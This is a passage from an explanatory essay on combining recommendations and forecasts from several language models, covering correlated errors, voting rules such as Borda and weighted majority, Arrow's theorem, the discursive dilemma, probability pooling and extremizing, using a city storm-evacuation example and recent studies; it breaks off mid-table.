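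Manrique and colleagues attribute the majority's poor result to correlated errors. If all fifteen council members had kept their actual accuracies, including the weakest at 57.7%, but erred independently, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. It was right only 84.3% of the time, so shared errors, rather than weak members, must account for most of the gap. The vote still beat the members' average score of 74.6% and would have ranked fifth if counted as a model.

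At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which is the score an oracle would get by picking a correct model whenever there was one. This is poor evidence of knowledge, because fifteen random guesses among four options would include at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time. Manrique and colleagues therefore seem too generous in concluding that the group "knows" the answer and that voting fails to recover it. It may be more informative that three or fewer models were right on 27 of the 305 questions, because no ordinary vote could be expected to get those right.

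The hardest questions also show some causes of shared errors. Some depended on a government resolution that the question didn't include, and at least one concerned a court ruling too recent to be in the models' training data. Adding another model with the same prompt and a similar training cut-off would not have supplied either document. On other questions, the correct option was "both" or "none of the above", and the models chose a more concrete one.

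Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option. The strongest models formed one group, and Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This fits what Kim and colleagues found, but it is weaker evidence of shared errors because the measure also counts agreement on right answers, and strong models agree on many of those.

#### Options that no member mentions

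On open questions, a council can also fail because every member leaves out the same thing. Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market in which each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of these shared rejections were presumably correct, but a council that combined the 20 shortlists could not have put forward any applicant whom all 20 had left out.

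Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses*, found a similar pattern in product recommendations. They work at Unusual, a firm that markets to AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. They asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic, both with web search, which brands they would recommend. On average, both providers' models recommended only about 35% of the brands that at least one of them recommended. Running the same model twice gave an overlap of 50% to 61%, so changing provider did add variety.

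The researchers then looked at the 7,763 cases in which neither provider recommended a relevant brand from the study's list of 533. In 7,313 of them (94%), the brand appeared neither in the search material the researchers could observe nor in either provider's answer. This was true of 77% of the cases involving leading brands and almost all of those involving small regional ones. Jack and colleagues conclude that this kind of failure "cannot be ensembled away". A council of the two providers could choose between the brands they disagreed about, but it had no recommendation to count for a brand that neither had found.

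The study counted a failure whenever neither provider recommended a relevant brand, but an answer that names a few good products has to leave most brands out. The two providers agreed about the stage at which a brand dropped out 95.1% of the time, only slightly above the 93.0% expected by chance, because both omitted brands so often. The study therefore shows that joint omission was common, but not how often the missing brand should have been recommended.

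### Choosing members for unlike errors

A council can somewhat reduce the correlation between its members' errors by choosing members that fail on different questions. In *SynthAVE*'s panel, the average error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Adding a judge from a new family therefore helps more than adding an existing judge with a new prompt. However, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that changing the family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training doesn't remove the shared errors.

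Turkmen and colleagues give an example in which a varied group of models outperformed a stronger one. The question was whether a certain kind of transport within nerve cells runs in both directions. Four models from different families, averaging 72% accuracy, reached the right answer by majority vote. A council of the strongest models, averaging 81%, got it wrong because nearly all its GPT models made the same error. Turkmen and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the point, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

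Their systematic test is more useful. They started with the most accurate model and added one model at a time, choosing whichever gave the most new information about the right answer, given the votes of the models already chosen. In one run on the medical questions, this produced a council of GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235b, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whereas four of the five most accurate models in that run came from OpenAI. On these questions, councils of five chosen this way were wrong 16.3% of the time on average, compared with 17.0% for councils of the five most accurate models. The gain on a general-knowledge test was also less than one percentage point.

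Penalising any overlap in the models' answers did not work, even when the method also rewarded accuracy. The method soon picked models that were right only about two-thirds of the time, and the council's error levelled off at around 17.3%. A weak model can easily disagree with a strong one by being wrong where the strong one is right.

To choose members by their errors, the organiser needs questions with known answers that resemble the ones the council will face. Turkmen and colleagues used about 6,700 labelled medical statements to choose the members and to learn what each pattern of votes implied. Even that many were too few for the full set of 12 models. Twelve yes-or-no votes can form 4,096 patterns, many of which were rare or absent in the data, and the larger councils did worse than the councils of five. The organiser would also have to repeat the measurements when companies replace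 their models, since a new version may fail on different questions. A city with records of 100 storms could learn which models are more accurate, but it would have trouble learning how five of them fail together.

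## Combining votes, rankings and weights

A council also needs a rule for combining its members' recommendations. Choosing one is easy when there are two options and all members have equal standing. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) summarises Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that majority voting is the only procedure that accepts every possible set of votes, gives all voters equal weight, treats both options alike and responds in the right direction when a voter changes sides. The choice is harder when there is a third option or when one member is known to be more reliable than the rest.

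### Four rules for the same rankings

Suppose seven models rank four plans for the storm: have everyone stay at home, open shelters for anyone who wants one, evacuate the city's low-lying districts tonight, or evacuate them at dawn.

| Models | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Stay | Tonight | Dawn | Shelters |
| 2 and 3 | Stay | Shelters | Tonight | Dawn |
| 4 and 5 | Shelters | Tonight | Dawn | Stay |
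| 6 and 7 | Tonight | Dawn | Shelters | Stay |

Plurality picks the option with the most first places, so staying wins with three. Majority rule requires more than half of the first places, so no option wins. The Borda count gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. Evacuating tonight wins with 14 points, against 12 for shelters, 9 for staying and 7 for dawn. Pairwise majority compares the options two at a time, and shelters beat each of the other options by four votes to three.

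Plurality looks worst here, since four of the seven models rank its winner last. The Borda count uses the whole ranking, but it treats the gaps between adjacent places as equal, although a ranking doesn't record their size. Pairwise majority avoids that assumption, but it doesn't always produce a winner.

### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Suppose three models rank staying, shelters and a full evacuation. The first ranks them in that order. The second ranks shelters first, then evacuation, then staying. The third ranks evacuation first, then staying, then shelters. By two votes to one, the models prefer staying to shelters, shelters to evacuation, and evacuation to staying. The majority preference is circular even though each model's ranking is consistent.

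A council could settle this as legislatures often do, by voting between two options and then putting the winner against the next. In this cycle, the plan left out of the first vote wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into one consistent collective ranking and also meet three modest conditions. The council must rank X above Y if every member does, its order of X and Y must depend only on how the members order those two, and no single member may dictate the result.

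The Borda count fails the condition about X and Y. If the city drops the dawn plan, which no model ranked first, and recounts with two points for first place and one for second, shelters get 8 points, leaving tonight gets 7 and staying gets 6. Shelters now win, although no model has changed how it ranks shelters against leaving tonight.

Arrow's theorem applies only when there are at least three options and the rule must handle every possible set of rankings. With some sets, pairwise majority never produces a cycle. This is the case, for example, if the plans run from least to most drastic and every model prefers plans closer to its own favourite. The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings alone, so a council that collects probabilities or scores can use information that rankings leave out. It concerns whether the collective ranking is coherent, not whether the top option is correct.

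### Giving better members more weight

May's condition of equal weight makes little sense if one member is right far more often than another. If evacuating and staying are equally likely to be right and the members err independently, the best weights can be calculated from each member's accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time recommends the correct option nine times as often as the wrong one, so its vote multiplies the odds of its option by 9. The vote of a model that is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

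If a model that is right 90% of the time votes to evacuate and four models that are each right 60% of the time vote to stay, the odds in favour of evacuating are 9/1.5⁴, or about 1.8 to 1. The city should therefore evacuate, even though most of the models voted to stay.

Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. A member with accuracy *p* gets the weight

*w* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

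and the council picks the option with the larger total. This rule is the best possible under the two assumptions, because for every pattern of votes it picks the option that is more probable given that pattern. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, published the result, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the same formula, citing work by Shapley from 1979.

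In natural logarithms, the 90% model has a weight of 2.20 and each 60% model has 0.41, so the four 60% models together have 1.62. The 90% model therefore always decides the vote, and the council is right 90% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right only 78.6% of the time.

Two more 60% models would bring the weaker members' total weight to 2.43, enough to overrule the expert when all six disagree with it. This would raise the council's accuracy only from 90% to 90.1%. Weaker members help more when there are several strong members who can disagree. In Shapley and Grofman's example of two members at 90% and three at 60%, a simple majority is right 87.7% of the time and the weighted vote 92.7%, because the weaker members break the tie when the two experts disagree.

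A member's weight depends only on its own accuracy, but its influence also depends on the accuracy of the other members. If three members are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, the best rule is to always follow the third. If the first member's accuracy rises to 65%, the best rule becomes a simple majority vote. A member that is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so its vote counts against the option it recommends.

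If the options aren't equally likely beforehand, the council also multiplies in the starting odds. If only one storm in ten requires evacuation, the odds in favor of evacuating start at 1 to 9. The 90% model's vote to evacuate then makes the odds even, so the other members' votes decide the outcome.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extends the formula to *K* options, with the weight log((*K* − 1)*p* / (1 − *p*)). With four options, a 90% model has a weight of 3.30 and a 60% model 1.50, so three 60% models that agree can outvote the 90% model. Agreement is stronger evidence with four options than with two because independent models that err would usually scatter over the three wrong options. Real models often choose the same wrong option, as Kim and colleagues found on the leaderboards, so this formula probably gives agreement too much weight.

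### Where the accuracies come from

The formula uses each member's true accuracy, which a council can at best estimate. With few labelled questions, the estimate can be badly wrong. For example, a model that gets five out of five right has an estimated accuracy of 100% and therefore an infinite weight.

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) shows that no rule based on such records is best for all possible accuracies. For very small samples, it analyses a more cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. With this weight, a single outstanding member can no longer outvote the others when it should. In the example, the expert's weight would be 0.4 and the four weaker models' weights would also total 0.4, a tie.

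Even the city's 100 past storms are too few to set the weights precisely. A model that was right about 90 of them probably has a true accuracy between 84% and 96%, which means a weight between 1.7 and 3.2. For a model that was right about 60, the range is roughly 50% to 70%. The right combined weight for four such models could be anywhere from almost zero to 3.4, so the city can't tell from its records whether they should be able to overrule the expert.

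With no labelled answers at all, a council can still learn something from how often its members agree. If two members with accuracies *p* and *q* err independently on questions with two options, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

*Towards Group Learning* (2022) uses this formula to model members who judge one another's competence. If a judge is right 60% of the time and an expert is right 90% of the time, they agree on only 58% of questions, so the expert looks mediocre to the judge.

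Three members are enough to correct for this. The quantity *a* = 2*p* − 1 is 0 for a coin-flipper and 1 for a perfect member, and two members agree at a rate of (1 + *a*₁*a*₂)/2. If A and B agree on 66% of questions, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 54%, the products of their *a* values are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third gives *a*² = 0.64 for A, so *a* is 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 70% for B and 60% for C. This method requires no answer key, but it does require assuming that the members do better than chance.

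It also depends entirely on the models making independent errors. Suppose A is right 90% of the time, while B and C are copies of one model that is right 60% of the time. B and C always agree, and each agrees with A on 58% of questions. The same arithmetic estimates the copies' accuracy at 100% and A's at 58%. A weighted vote based on these estimates would follow the copies every time.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

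Weighting can't make a correct minority prevail if nothing in its record distinguishes it from the majority. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) found a way to recover a correct minority answer from a group of people by asking one additional question. Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people answer yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg.

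Each respondent answers and predicts how others will answer. Those who vote "yes" expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who vote "no" mostly know that Harrisburg is the capital, but they also know that many people don't, so they expect to be in the minority. The average predicted share of "yes" votes is therefore very high, and the actual share falls short of it. This makes "no" the "surprisingly popular" answer, so the rule picks it.

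Prelec and colleagues explain why this works with two possible worlds. Say 60% of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. Respondents know these figures but not which world they live in, so they predict a yes share between 60% and 90%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so the actual share is 60%, which is below the predictions. Comparing the votes with the predictions therefore shows which world is real, while the majority vote doesn't because it is yes in both.

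Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for the capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split and there was little for the rule to correct. The art prices show how a majority can be worse than its members. The average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Nearly all the professionals shared the prior belief that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that belief once for each of them.

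The "surprisingly popular" rule depends on some respondents knowing the answer and knowing that others are mistaken. If the available evidence misleads everyone, the rule's answer will be wrong too.

#### Reversing the rule for language models

Ai and colleagues adapted the idea to language models and found that it did worse than majority voting. They calculated the predictions from the models' answers to a whole set of questions, rather than asking the models for them. For example, they calculated how often GPT-4o chose an option when Phi-4 had chosen it.

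One of the paper's examples has two options and four models. Two models are always right, and two guess at random. When both guessers choose the wrong option, the vote is two against two. Because the two perfect models always agree, the rule calculates an expected 2.33 votes for the correct option. That option gets only 2, so the rule picks the wrong one.

Their alternative, Inverse Surprising Popularity, calculates expected votes from the answers the models did not give. For each pair of models, it looks up how often the first gives each answer when the second gives an answer other than its current one. It averages these figures over the pairs, adds up the expected votes for each option, and picks the option whose actual votes exceed its expected votes by the most. In the example, the correct option has 1.67 expected votes, gets 2 and wins. Over all the ways the guessers could vote, the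 inverse rule is always right, majority voting is right 87.5% of the time and the original rule 75%.

With two options, both rules amount to weighted votes. Let *r* be twice a model's average rate of agreement with the other members, minus 1. The model's vote counts as 1 − *r* under surprising popularity and as 1 + *r* under the inverse rule. Surprising popularity therefore gives less weight to models that usually agree with the rest, and the inverse rule gives them more. Giving them more weight is right if they agree because they are accurate, but not if they agree because they are near-copies.

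Ai and colleagues also use agreement to estimate the accuracies for the logarithmic weights, a method they call Optimal Weight. One version uses the accuracies that best explain the observed agreement. Another estimates them by treating the inverse rule's answers as correct. The researchers tested the methods on UltraFeedback, where a model must predict which of two chatbot answers people or graders preferred; on MMLU, a four-option exam; and on health data from the non-profit ARMMAN, where a model must predict which mothers will drop out of an information programme. The council consisted of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, all from 2024.

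| Test | Majority | Inverse rule | Optimal Weight | Best single model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The gains over majority voting are small but consistent. In 16 councils on the three tests, one version of Optimal Weight beat majority voting in 98% of cases, by up to 14 points when the members were very unequal or weak. But on MMLU, GPT-4o alone did better than every method. Ai and colleagues consider this comparison unfair because nobody can identify the best model without labels. That is true for a new kind of question, but GPT-4o was already widely known to be strong at exams like MMLU.

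They then used all eight of their models, adding a weaker relative of each of the four. Optimal Weight still beat the majority vote, but it scored lower than it had with four models, for example 88.6% instead of 90.4% on MMLU. Good weights reduced the harm from the extra models but did not eliminate it.

Others have so far used the original rule only tentatively. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) includes a variant among four ways of combining marks from three models, but presents the results as exploratory because the variant departs from the standard method.

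### Duplicate options and duplicate members

Near-duplicate options can distort a vote. Among the four storm plans, evacuating tonight and evacuating at dawn are near-duplicates, and all seven models rank them next to each other. The economist Nicolaus Tideman called such options clones. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) gives his definition, in which a set of options are clones if no voter ranks any other option between them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing a clone never changes whether an option outside the set wins, and if removing a winning clone always makes another clone from the set win.

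The Borda count fails this test because adding dawn to the ballot changes the winner from shelters to tonight. Each model that prefers tonight to shelters ranks dawn between them, which widens the gap in points. Plurality fails in the opposite direction. If six of ten models want to evacuate the districts but split evenly between tonight and dawn, staying wins with four votes. Pairwise majority picks shelters with or without the dawn plan. The test matters for councils whose members propose the options, because several models may well suggest slightly different versions of one idea.

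Tideman's condition does not protect against duplicate members. If a model is on the council under two names, any rule that treats members equally will count it twice.

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compares the results of 17 models that answer questions about images. The models came from eight families, and five were from the Qwen2.5-VL family. On VQAv2, one of three test sets, the correlation between two models' results was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families.

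Bugaud's remedy is to vote in two rounds. First, the models in each family vote, with each model's vote weighted by its accuracy. Each family then casts one vote, weighted by how accurate its internal vote is. In 1984, Shapley and Grofman suggested much the same method for blocs of human voters. In one of their examples, nine voters form three blocs. In each bloc, one voter, whose identity is unknown, is always wrong, and the other two are each right 90% of the time. A majority of all nine voters is right 88.6% of the time, while a majority of the three bloc majorities is right 90.5% of the time.

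According to Bugaud, family voting should beat an ordinary weighted vote when errors are more correlated within families than between them, every family is right more than half the time, and the families differ in size. The table gives the accuracy on all three test sets.

| Method | VQAv2 | TextVQA | GQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best single model | 86.3% | 82.9% | 64.3% |
| Vote weighted by accuracy | 86.7% | 85.9% | 64.0% |
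| Family voting | 86.6% | 85.3% | 64.2% |
| Partial correction for family size | 86.9% | 86.1% | 64.3% |
| Trained scoring of answers | 87.4% | 86.5% | 66.5% |

The conditions don't predict these results well. Bugaud says all three hold on VQAv2, but family voting did slightly worse there than the ordinary weighted vote. On GQA, family voting did slightly better, even though one family was right only 41% of the time. The argument for the conditions is a proof sketch that covers only questions with two options.

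Bugaud puts more emphasis on questions that the best model answers correctly but the majority gets wrong, which make up 1.5% to 6.5% of each test. The ordinary weighted vote gets none of these right, and family voting gets 18% to 26%. But because these are all questions the vote got wrong, almost any other rule would look better on them. Family voting also made some right answers wrong. On VQAv2, it corrected 375 answers and spoiled 404.

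The partial correction is more dependable. It divides each model's weight by its family's size raised to the power 0.4, so five equally accurate models from one family count as about 2.6 votes instead of five or one. It also gives more weight to families with a strong member. It beat the ordinary weighted vote on all three tests, but by at most about 0.3 points. Keeping only the best model of each family did almost as well on VQAv2 and GQA with fewer than half the models, and that saving may matter more than the small gain in accuracy to someone who pays for every answer.

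The largest gains came from training a separate program to score each proposed answer, using features such as how many models and model families supported it and how accurate they were. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (Kallem, 2026) took a similar approach with three small language models. Its program also considered how similar the answers were, how sound the reasoning looked and each model's stated confidence. Kallem reports accuracy 4.6 points above the best model and 8.1 above majority voting. The test had only 800 questions. Kallem also describes drawing 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which was published with 817, so the results call for some caution.

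All these methods need labelled answers. Bugaud calculated the weights for family voting from the same questions used to test it, so the method could do somewhat worse on new questions.

### Votes on linked questions

A council that votes on several connected questions can contradict itself even if none of its members does. Suppose the city should evacuate only if dangerous flooding is likely and the roads out are open.

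| Member | Is a flood likely? | Are the roads open? | Evacuate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for evacuating and a majority rejects the evacuation. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Lawyers know it as the doctrinal paradox, because panels of judges can face it when they vote on the elements of a case.

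List and Pettit (2002) proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. For linked propositions like these, no procedure can meet four conditions at once. It would have to accept any consistent judgments from the members and always return a complete and consistent set. It would also have to treat all members equally and decide every proposition in the same way, using only the members' judgments on that proposition.

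As with Arrow's theorem, a council can avoid the contradiction by giving up a requirement. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that the contradiction disappears if the members can be ordered in a line so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side and all those who reject it are on the other. The three members in the table can't be ordered this way. A council could also adopt one member's whole set of judgments, which is sure to be consistent.

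More commonly, a council votes on only some of the questions and derives the rest. If it votes on the premises, it accepts that a flood is likely and that the roads are open, so it recommends evacuating. If it votes only on the conclusion, it recommends staying.

Which is more accurate depends on the situation. Suppose each of the three members is right about each premise 70% of the time, and all their errors are independent. The council's chances of reaching the right decision are then as follows.

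| Situation | Vote on premises | Vote on conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flood likely and roads open | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| Only one of these is true | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| Neither is true | 95.3% | 97.7% |

Voting on the premises catches more of the storms that call for evacuation, but it also leads to more needless evacuations. If the four possible combinations are equally common, the two methods are right almost equally often, 80.7% and 80.9% of the time. The better choice for three members then depends on which mistake does more harm.

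As the council grows, the balance shifts toward voting on the premises. A very large council would almost always be right about each premise. But if it voted on the conclusion, it would almost always reject evacuation even when evacuation is right, because each member would then accept both premises only 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7).

The contradiction can also arise in text. If a program combines several memos by keeping every claim that most of them contain, it could produce a memo in which a flood is likely, the roads are open and nobody should evacuate. Voting on the premises would prevent this, but only if the members all base their conclusions on the same premises. A member that recommends evacuating people by boat doesn't need open roads, yet its honest "no" on whether the roads are open would count against evacuation.

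## Averaging estimates and probabilities

Voting and averaging can lead to opposite decisions, as they did for the mayor's first storm. Suppose five models put the chance of dangerous flooding from another storm at 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. If they vote on whether it will flood, the result is no by four to one, but their mean estimate is 0.42, well above the 0.25 at which the city now evacuates. The models should have voted on whether the chance exceeds 0.25, and the result would then have been yes by four to one.

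The median of the five probabilities is 0.3. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, gives 0.33. The log-odds mean averages the logarithms of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and converts the result back into a probability. This is equivalent to using the geometric mean of the odds (here, the fifth root of their product). The five odds are 0.25, 0.43, 0.43, 0.67 and 9, and their geometric mean is 0.77, which gives a probability of 0.77/1.77, or about 0.44.

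Researchers often score a forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average of these squares over many questions is the Brier score. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Way of averaging | Pooled probability | Squared error if it floods | Squared error if it doesn't |
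| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.42 | 0.336 | 0.176 |
| Log-odds mean | 0.44 | 0.318 | 0.190 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.33 | 0.444 | 0.111 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.490 | 0.090 |

### Why the mean beats the average member

In the mid-1990s, Krogh and Vedelsby published an identity that holds for any set of forecasts:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the members − spread of the members

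The spread is the members' average squared distance from their mean. If the flood comes, the five squared errors are 0.64, 0.49, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.01, which average 0.398. Subtracting the spread of 0.062 gives 0.336, the squared error of the mean, as in the table.

*Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves the identity in a few lines. The proof splits each member's error into the error of the mean and the member's distance from the mean. Squaring this sum produces a cross term for each member, but the cross terms cancel because the distances above and below the mean add up to zero. This form of the identity applies only to squared error. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) uses it to analyse groups of forecasting models and cites a generalisation to other measures.

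Since the spread is never negative, the mean is never worse than the average member, and it is better whenever any members disagree. This holds even if the members are not competent or independent, but shared errors reduce the benefit because they reduce the spread.

The identity does not guarantee that the mean beats the best member. If the flood doesn't come, the mean's squared error of 0.176 is lower than the members' average of 0.238 but higher than the errors of four of the five. The mean beats the best member only if the spread exceeds the gap between the average member's error and the best member's. Suppose one model has a Brier score of 0.10 and another 0.20. Their average score is 0.15, so the spread must exceed 0.05, which requires the two forecasts to differ typically by more than about 45 percentage points.

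More spread doesn't necessarily make a council more accurate, because changing a forecast usually changes the members' average error too. If the model that said 0.2 had said 0 and the flood came, the spread would rise from 0.062 to 0.086, but the mean's error would also rise, from 0.336 to 0.384. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, therefore cautions that the identity can't by itself show that making a crowd more diverse makes it more accurate.

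### Linear and logarithmic pooling

Statisticians call the mean of the probabilities linear pooling and the mean of the log-odds logarithmic pooling. In linear pooling, the pooled probability of an outcome depends only on the probabilities that members assign to that outcome. Logarithmic pooling gives much more influence than linear pooling does to a member that assigns an outcome a probability near zero.

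*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example in which logarithmic pooling helps. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw it. Each expert gives the bed they checked a probability of 0.04% and splits the rest equally between the other two. Linear pooling gives the third bed 49.98%, the same as each expert did. Logarithmic pooling gives it about 94.6%.

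The same sensitivity does harm when a member is wrongly confident. If the flood model that estimated 0.2 had estimated 0.001, the mean would have fallen only from 0.42 to 0.38, but the log-odds mean would have fallen from 0.44 to 0.20. Because 0.20 is below the city's threshold, one model's error would have stopped the evacuation.

Logarithmic pooling handles new evidence more consistently than linear pooling. Suppose a second tide gauge gives a reading that doubles the odds of a flood. Logarithmic pooling gives 61% whether the members update their estimates before pooling or the council updates the pooled estimate afterwards. Linear pooling gives 56% if the members update first and 59% if the council pools first.

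### Extremizing

Averaging can understate what the members know between them. In another example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, two experts estimate the chance that a coin will land heads, starting from the assumption that all biases are equally likely. Each expert sees one flip land heads and raises their estimate from 1/2 to 2/3. The right pooled estimate is 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 3/4 if they saw different flips, because two heads are stronger evidence than one. Linear and logarithmic pooling give 2/3 in both cases.

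Extremizing is meant to correct this by moving the pooled probability away from one half. A common method multiplies the log-odds by a constant greater than 1. With a constant of √3 (about 1.73), an estimate of 2/3 becomes 0.77, and the mean flood forecast of 0.42 becomes 0.36.

That second result may move in the wrong direction. If only one such storm in ten causes dangerous flooding, all five models gave estimates above the base rate. If they did so for different reasons, the pooled probability should be higher than 0.42. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, therefore measure extremizing from the base rate instead of from one half. It rains on about 10% of days in Phoenix, so by their definition a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast. Applying the constant √3 to the distance from a base rate of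 10% turns 0.42 into 0.74.

Both versions can be wrong if the members share their information. Five models that read the same tide gauge are like the two experts who saw the same flip, so their agreement adds little evidence. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that shared information tends to reduce how much the average should be extremized, and can mean it should move back toward the base rate instead. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) also finds that extremizing is not guaranteed to help. In its model, though, a pool whose members have unequal amounts of information should be extremized more often than not.

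Extremizing can also help because a model may hedge by keeping its probabilities too close to one half. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that searches for news and makes ten forecasts for each question. Multiplying the log-odds of their mean by √3 improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Ten runs of one system probably share much of their information, so the gain may come mostly from correcting the hedging.

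The same constant doesn't suit every system. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), it worsened the Brier score of another set of averaged forecasts from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Extremizing worsens any forecast on the wrong side of one half, so a city should test the constant on past storms before using it.

### Protecting the average from a faulty member

The model that gave 0.9 may have relied on data from a broken gauge. If so, the median and the trimmed mean are safer than the mean. Changing the 0.9 to 0.5 would lower the mean from 0.42 to 0.34 but would not change the median or the trimmed mean. With five members, the median stays within the range of the sound forecasts even if two members are faulty, while a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end tolerates only one faulty member.

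The median can mislead when the outlier is right. The fifth model may have been the only one to find a report that a flood barrier was failing. The median would then discard the most useful information the council has, and if the flood comes, its squared error is 0.490, compared with 0.336 for the mean. The five numbers would be the same if the fifth model were simply mistaken, so the mayor could tell the two cases apart only from the models' reasons.

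The choice of averaging method matters less when the forecasts come from repeated runs of one system. With ten forecasts per question, *AIA Forecaster* reports Brier scores of 0.1140 for the mean, 0.1142 for the trimmed mean and 0.1138 for the median, compared with 0.1182 for a single forecast. On a different set of questions, most of the benefit of combining forecasts came from the first five.

None of these averages removes an error that all the models share. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* found such an error in three models that marked 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. All three gave weak work too many marks and strong work too few, although GPT-5.4 was prompted to counter this tendency. Combining the marks didn't remove the error, and a weighted mean was statistically indistinguishable from the best single model at each university.

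### Crowds of forecasting models

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of averaging language models' forecasts in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*. They put 31 yes-or-no questions from a live forecasting tournament to 12 models and took the median. The models' Brier score (lower is better) was 0.20, compared with 0.19 for a crowd of 925 people. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few questions, the test could have missed a fairly large one. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, so the median did not beat the best single model. The models also leaned toward yes, forecasting 57% on average when only 45% of the events happened.

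Douven's July 2026 study used 15 newer and older models and 254 questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market where traders bet on events and the price serves as a probability. The models could not search the web. Douven compared the mean, median, log-odds mean and harmonic mean of the forecasts with two programs that learned from earlier questions how to combine them. One was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the forecasts into a probability, and the other was a small neural network.

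A model can seem to predict an event when its training data already includes the outcome, a problem called contamination. On the original 208 questions, the average forecast of five small models run locally had a Brier score 35.8% worse than that of ten cloud models (0.345 against 0.254). On 94 questions settled after all the models' training data ended, the gap was only 8.9% (0.340 against 0.312). The small models scored about the same on both sets, so the later questions were probably not much harder. Much of the cloud models' lead on the original questions seems to have come from contamination.

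The scores on the 94 uncontaminated questions were also poor, and only the logistic regression, at 0.241, did better than always saying 50%. The neural network scored 0.264. Of the four formulas, the mean of all 15 models scored 0.313, the median scored 0.343, and the other two did worse.

Douven attributes the gain from learned weights to differences between the models' errors. The logistic regression gave larger weights to models whose errors were less correlated with the others', but not to models that were more accurate. With only 15 models, this is weak evidence. The gain may instead have come from the learned weights pulling overconfident forecasts back toward the middle. The logistic regression beat the mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from large improvements on a minority of them.

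The market did much better. Douven used its price on the date each model's training data ended, so that the market had no advantage from later news. The models' Brier scores were still 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as the market's. The mean of all 15 models scored 0.266 on the original questions, compared with 0.132 for the market on the latest of those dates, even though contamination favoured the models.

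Douven suggests that the contrast with the 2024 study comes from the human benchmark, because market traders keep reacting to news and to one another. The ban on web searches may matter as much. On 64 live markets, the system in *AIA Forecaster* scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. That difference is far larger than any between averaging formulas.

#### How often an average beats the best model

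*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of models with a stronger third model. The researchers took 70 forecasters from ForecastBench, a public forecasting test, and sorted them into 16 overlapping groups whose members had answered the same questions. Within each group, they combined every pair that did not include the best model, for a total of 1,121 pairs.

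| Rule | Pairs at least as good as both members | Pairs at least as good as the group's best model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 66% | 6% |
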